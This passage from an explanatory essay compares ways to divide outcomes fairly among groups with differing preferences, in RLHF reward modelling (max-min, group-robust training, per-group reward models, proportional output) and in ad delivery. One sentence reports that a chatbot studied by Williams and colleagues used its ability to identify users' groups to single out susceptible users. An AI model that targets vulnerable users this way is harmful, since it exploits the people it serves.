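Suppose 70% of users value answer A at 1 and B at 0, the other 30% value B at 1 and A at 0, and everyone values a compromise, C, at 0.6. Always giving A produces the highest average value, 0.7, but the minority gets nothing. The max–min policy always gives C, so everyone gets 0.6 and the average falls by 14%.

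This objective requires a common scale for the groups' scores, which comparisons do not provide. The Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between scores within a group, so adding 1 to all the minority's scores would not change its predicted choices. But the majority would then count as the worst-off group, and the max–min policy would switch from C to A. Developers can avoid this by, for instance, setting each group's average score under the reference model to zero, but that is a decision about fairness that they cannot derive from the data.

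Group-robust training fits a model to reduce its prediction error for the group it currently predicts worst. If 70% of raters always choose A and 30% always choose B, standard RLHF at β = 0.1 almost always gives A. Group-robust training of one shared reward model would push the difference between the scores of A and B to zero, where both groups have the same error. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the policy would then give each answer half the time, even if the minority made up only 1% of raters. The version that Hashimoto and colleagues used needs no group labels because it gives extra weight to whoever has high losses, so it cannot easily distinguish a minority from raters who made mistakes.

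Developers can also keep the groups apart entirely. In the simulation described earlier, Gopinadh and colleagues did this by clustering raters according to the average content and length of the answers they had preferred, which did not require knowing anyone's group. Overall agreement with raters' choices rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, which is too large a rise to blame on chance. The difference between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points, but this could be chance, because the test set had only about 80 comparisons per group (240 in total) and the standard error of a difference between two groups is 7 or 8 points. The researchers did not train a language model on the new rewards.

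Separate reward models for each group change who receives which answer more than how strongly the policy favours it. With the 70% and 30% who always disagree, each group would get its own favourite, so answers overall would split 70 to 30 without any change to β. But within a group whose members split 55 to 45, the favourite would still make up 88% of answers at β = 0.1. The model must also work out which group a user belongs to, and the same ability let the chatbot studied by Williams and colleagues single out susceptible users.

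### Which division to aim for, and who pays

Each of these methods has a built-in target. Group-robust training can give a group of 1% as much influence as everyone else, while preference matching gives it 1%. The VRS bases each group's target on its share of recent advertising, so a group that saw few ads last month has a lower target this month. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, objects to this and wants goals that do not depend on what the platform delivered before. The state agency that worked with Corpus and Koenecke chose a target that matched the state's population, half men and half women.

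The argument for leaving delivery unequal is efficiency. Corpus and Koenecke cite Baumann and colleagues, who argue that if groups really do engage at different rates, forcing equal delivery lowers performance even when the platform's predictions are perfect. This argument is strong when the ads are for shoes, but weaker when they are for housing or public services, where a click is a poor measure of what someone loses by never seeing the ad.

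For language models, majority rule also satisfies the most people when each user gets one answer and the model cannot tell users apart. If 80% of users want A and 20% want B, always giving A satisfies 80% of them. A proportional policy, which gives A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, satisfies 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. Under it, members of the majority get their preferred answer 80% of the time instead of always, and members of the minority get theirs 20% of the time instead of never. With a 55% majority, the proportional policy lowers overall satisfaction by only 4.5 points. As with the two photographs, a fairer division lowers the total least when the preference is slight.

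The case for proportional output is stronger when people use a model to learn what others think. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where the right choice depends on how many customers prefer each. Under standard RLHF at β = 0.1, a 60% preference and a 90% preference would both look close to unanimous, so the chain could not tell how divided its customers were.

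In advertising, the platform decides who pays for limiting the amplification. Under the VRS, advertisers pay more per person and fewer people see the ads. Imana and colleagues propose that Meta could promise not to reduce an ad's total impressions, or change how it sets prices so that it absorbs part of the cost. A discount of 5.2%, or $52 on a $1,000 budget, would compensate the wedding photographer for the likes lost to an even split. If neither Meta nor the photographer accepts that cost, the darker-skinned couple's share of the views can fall from half to almost nothing.
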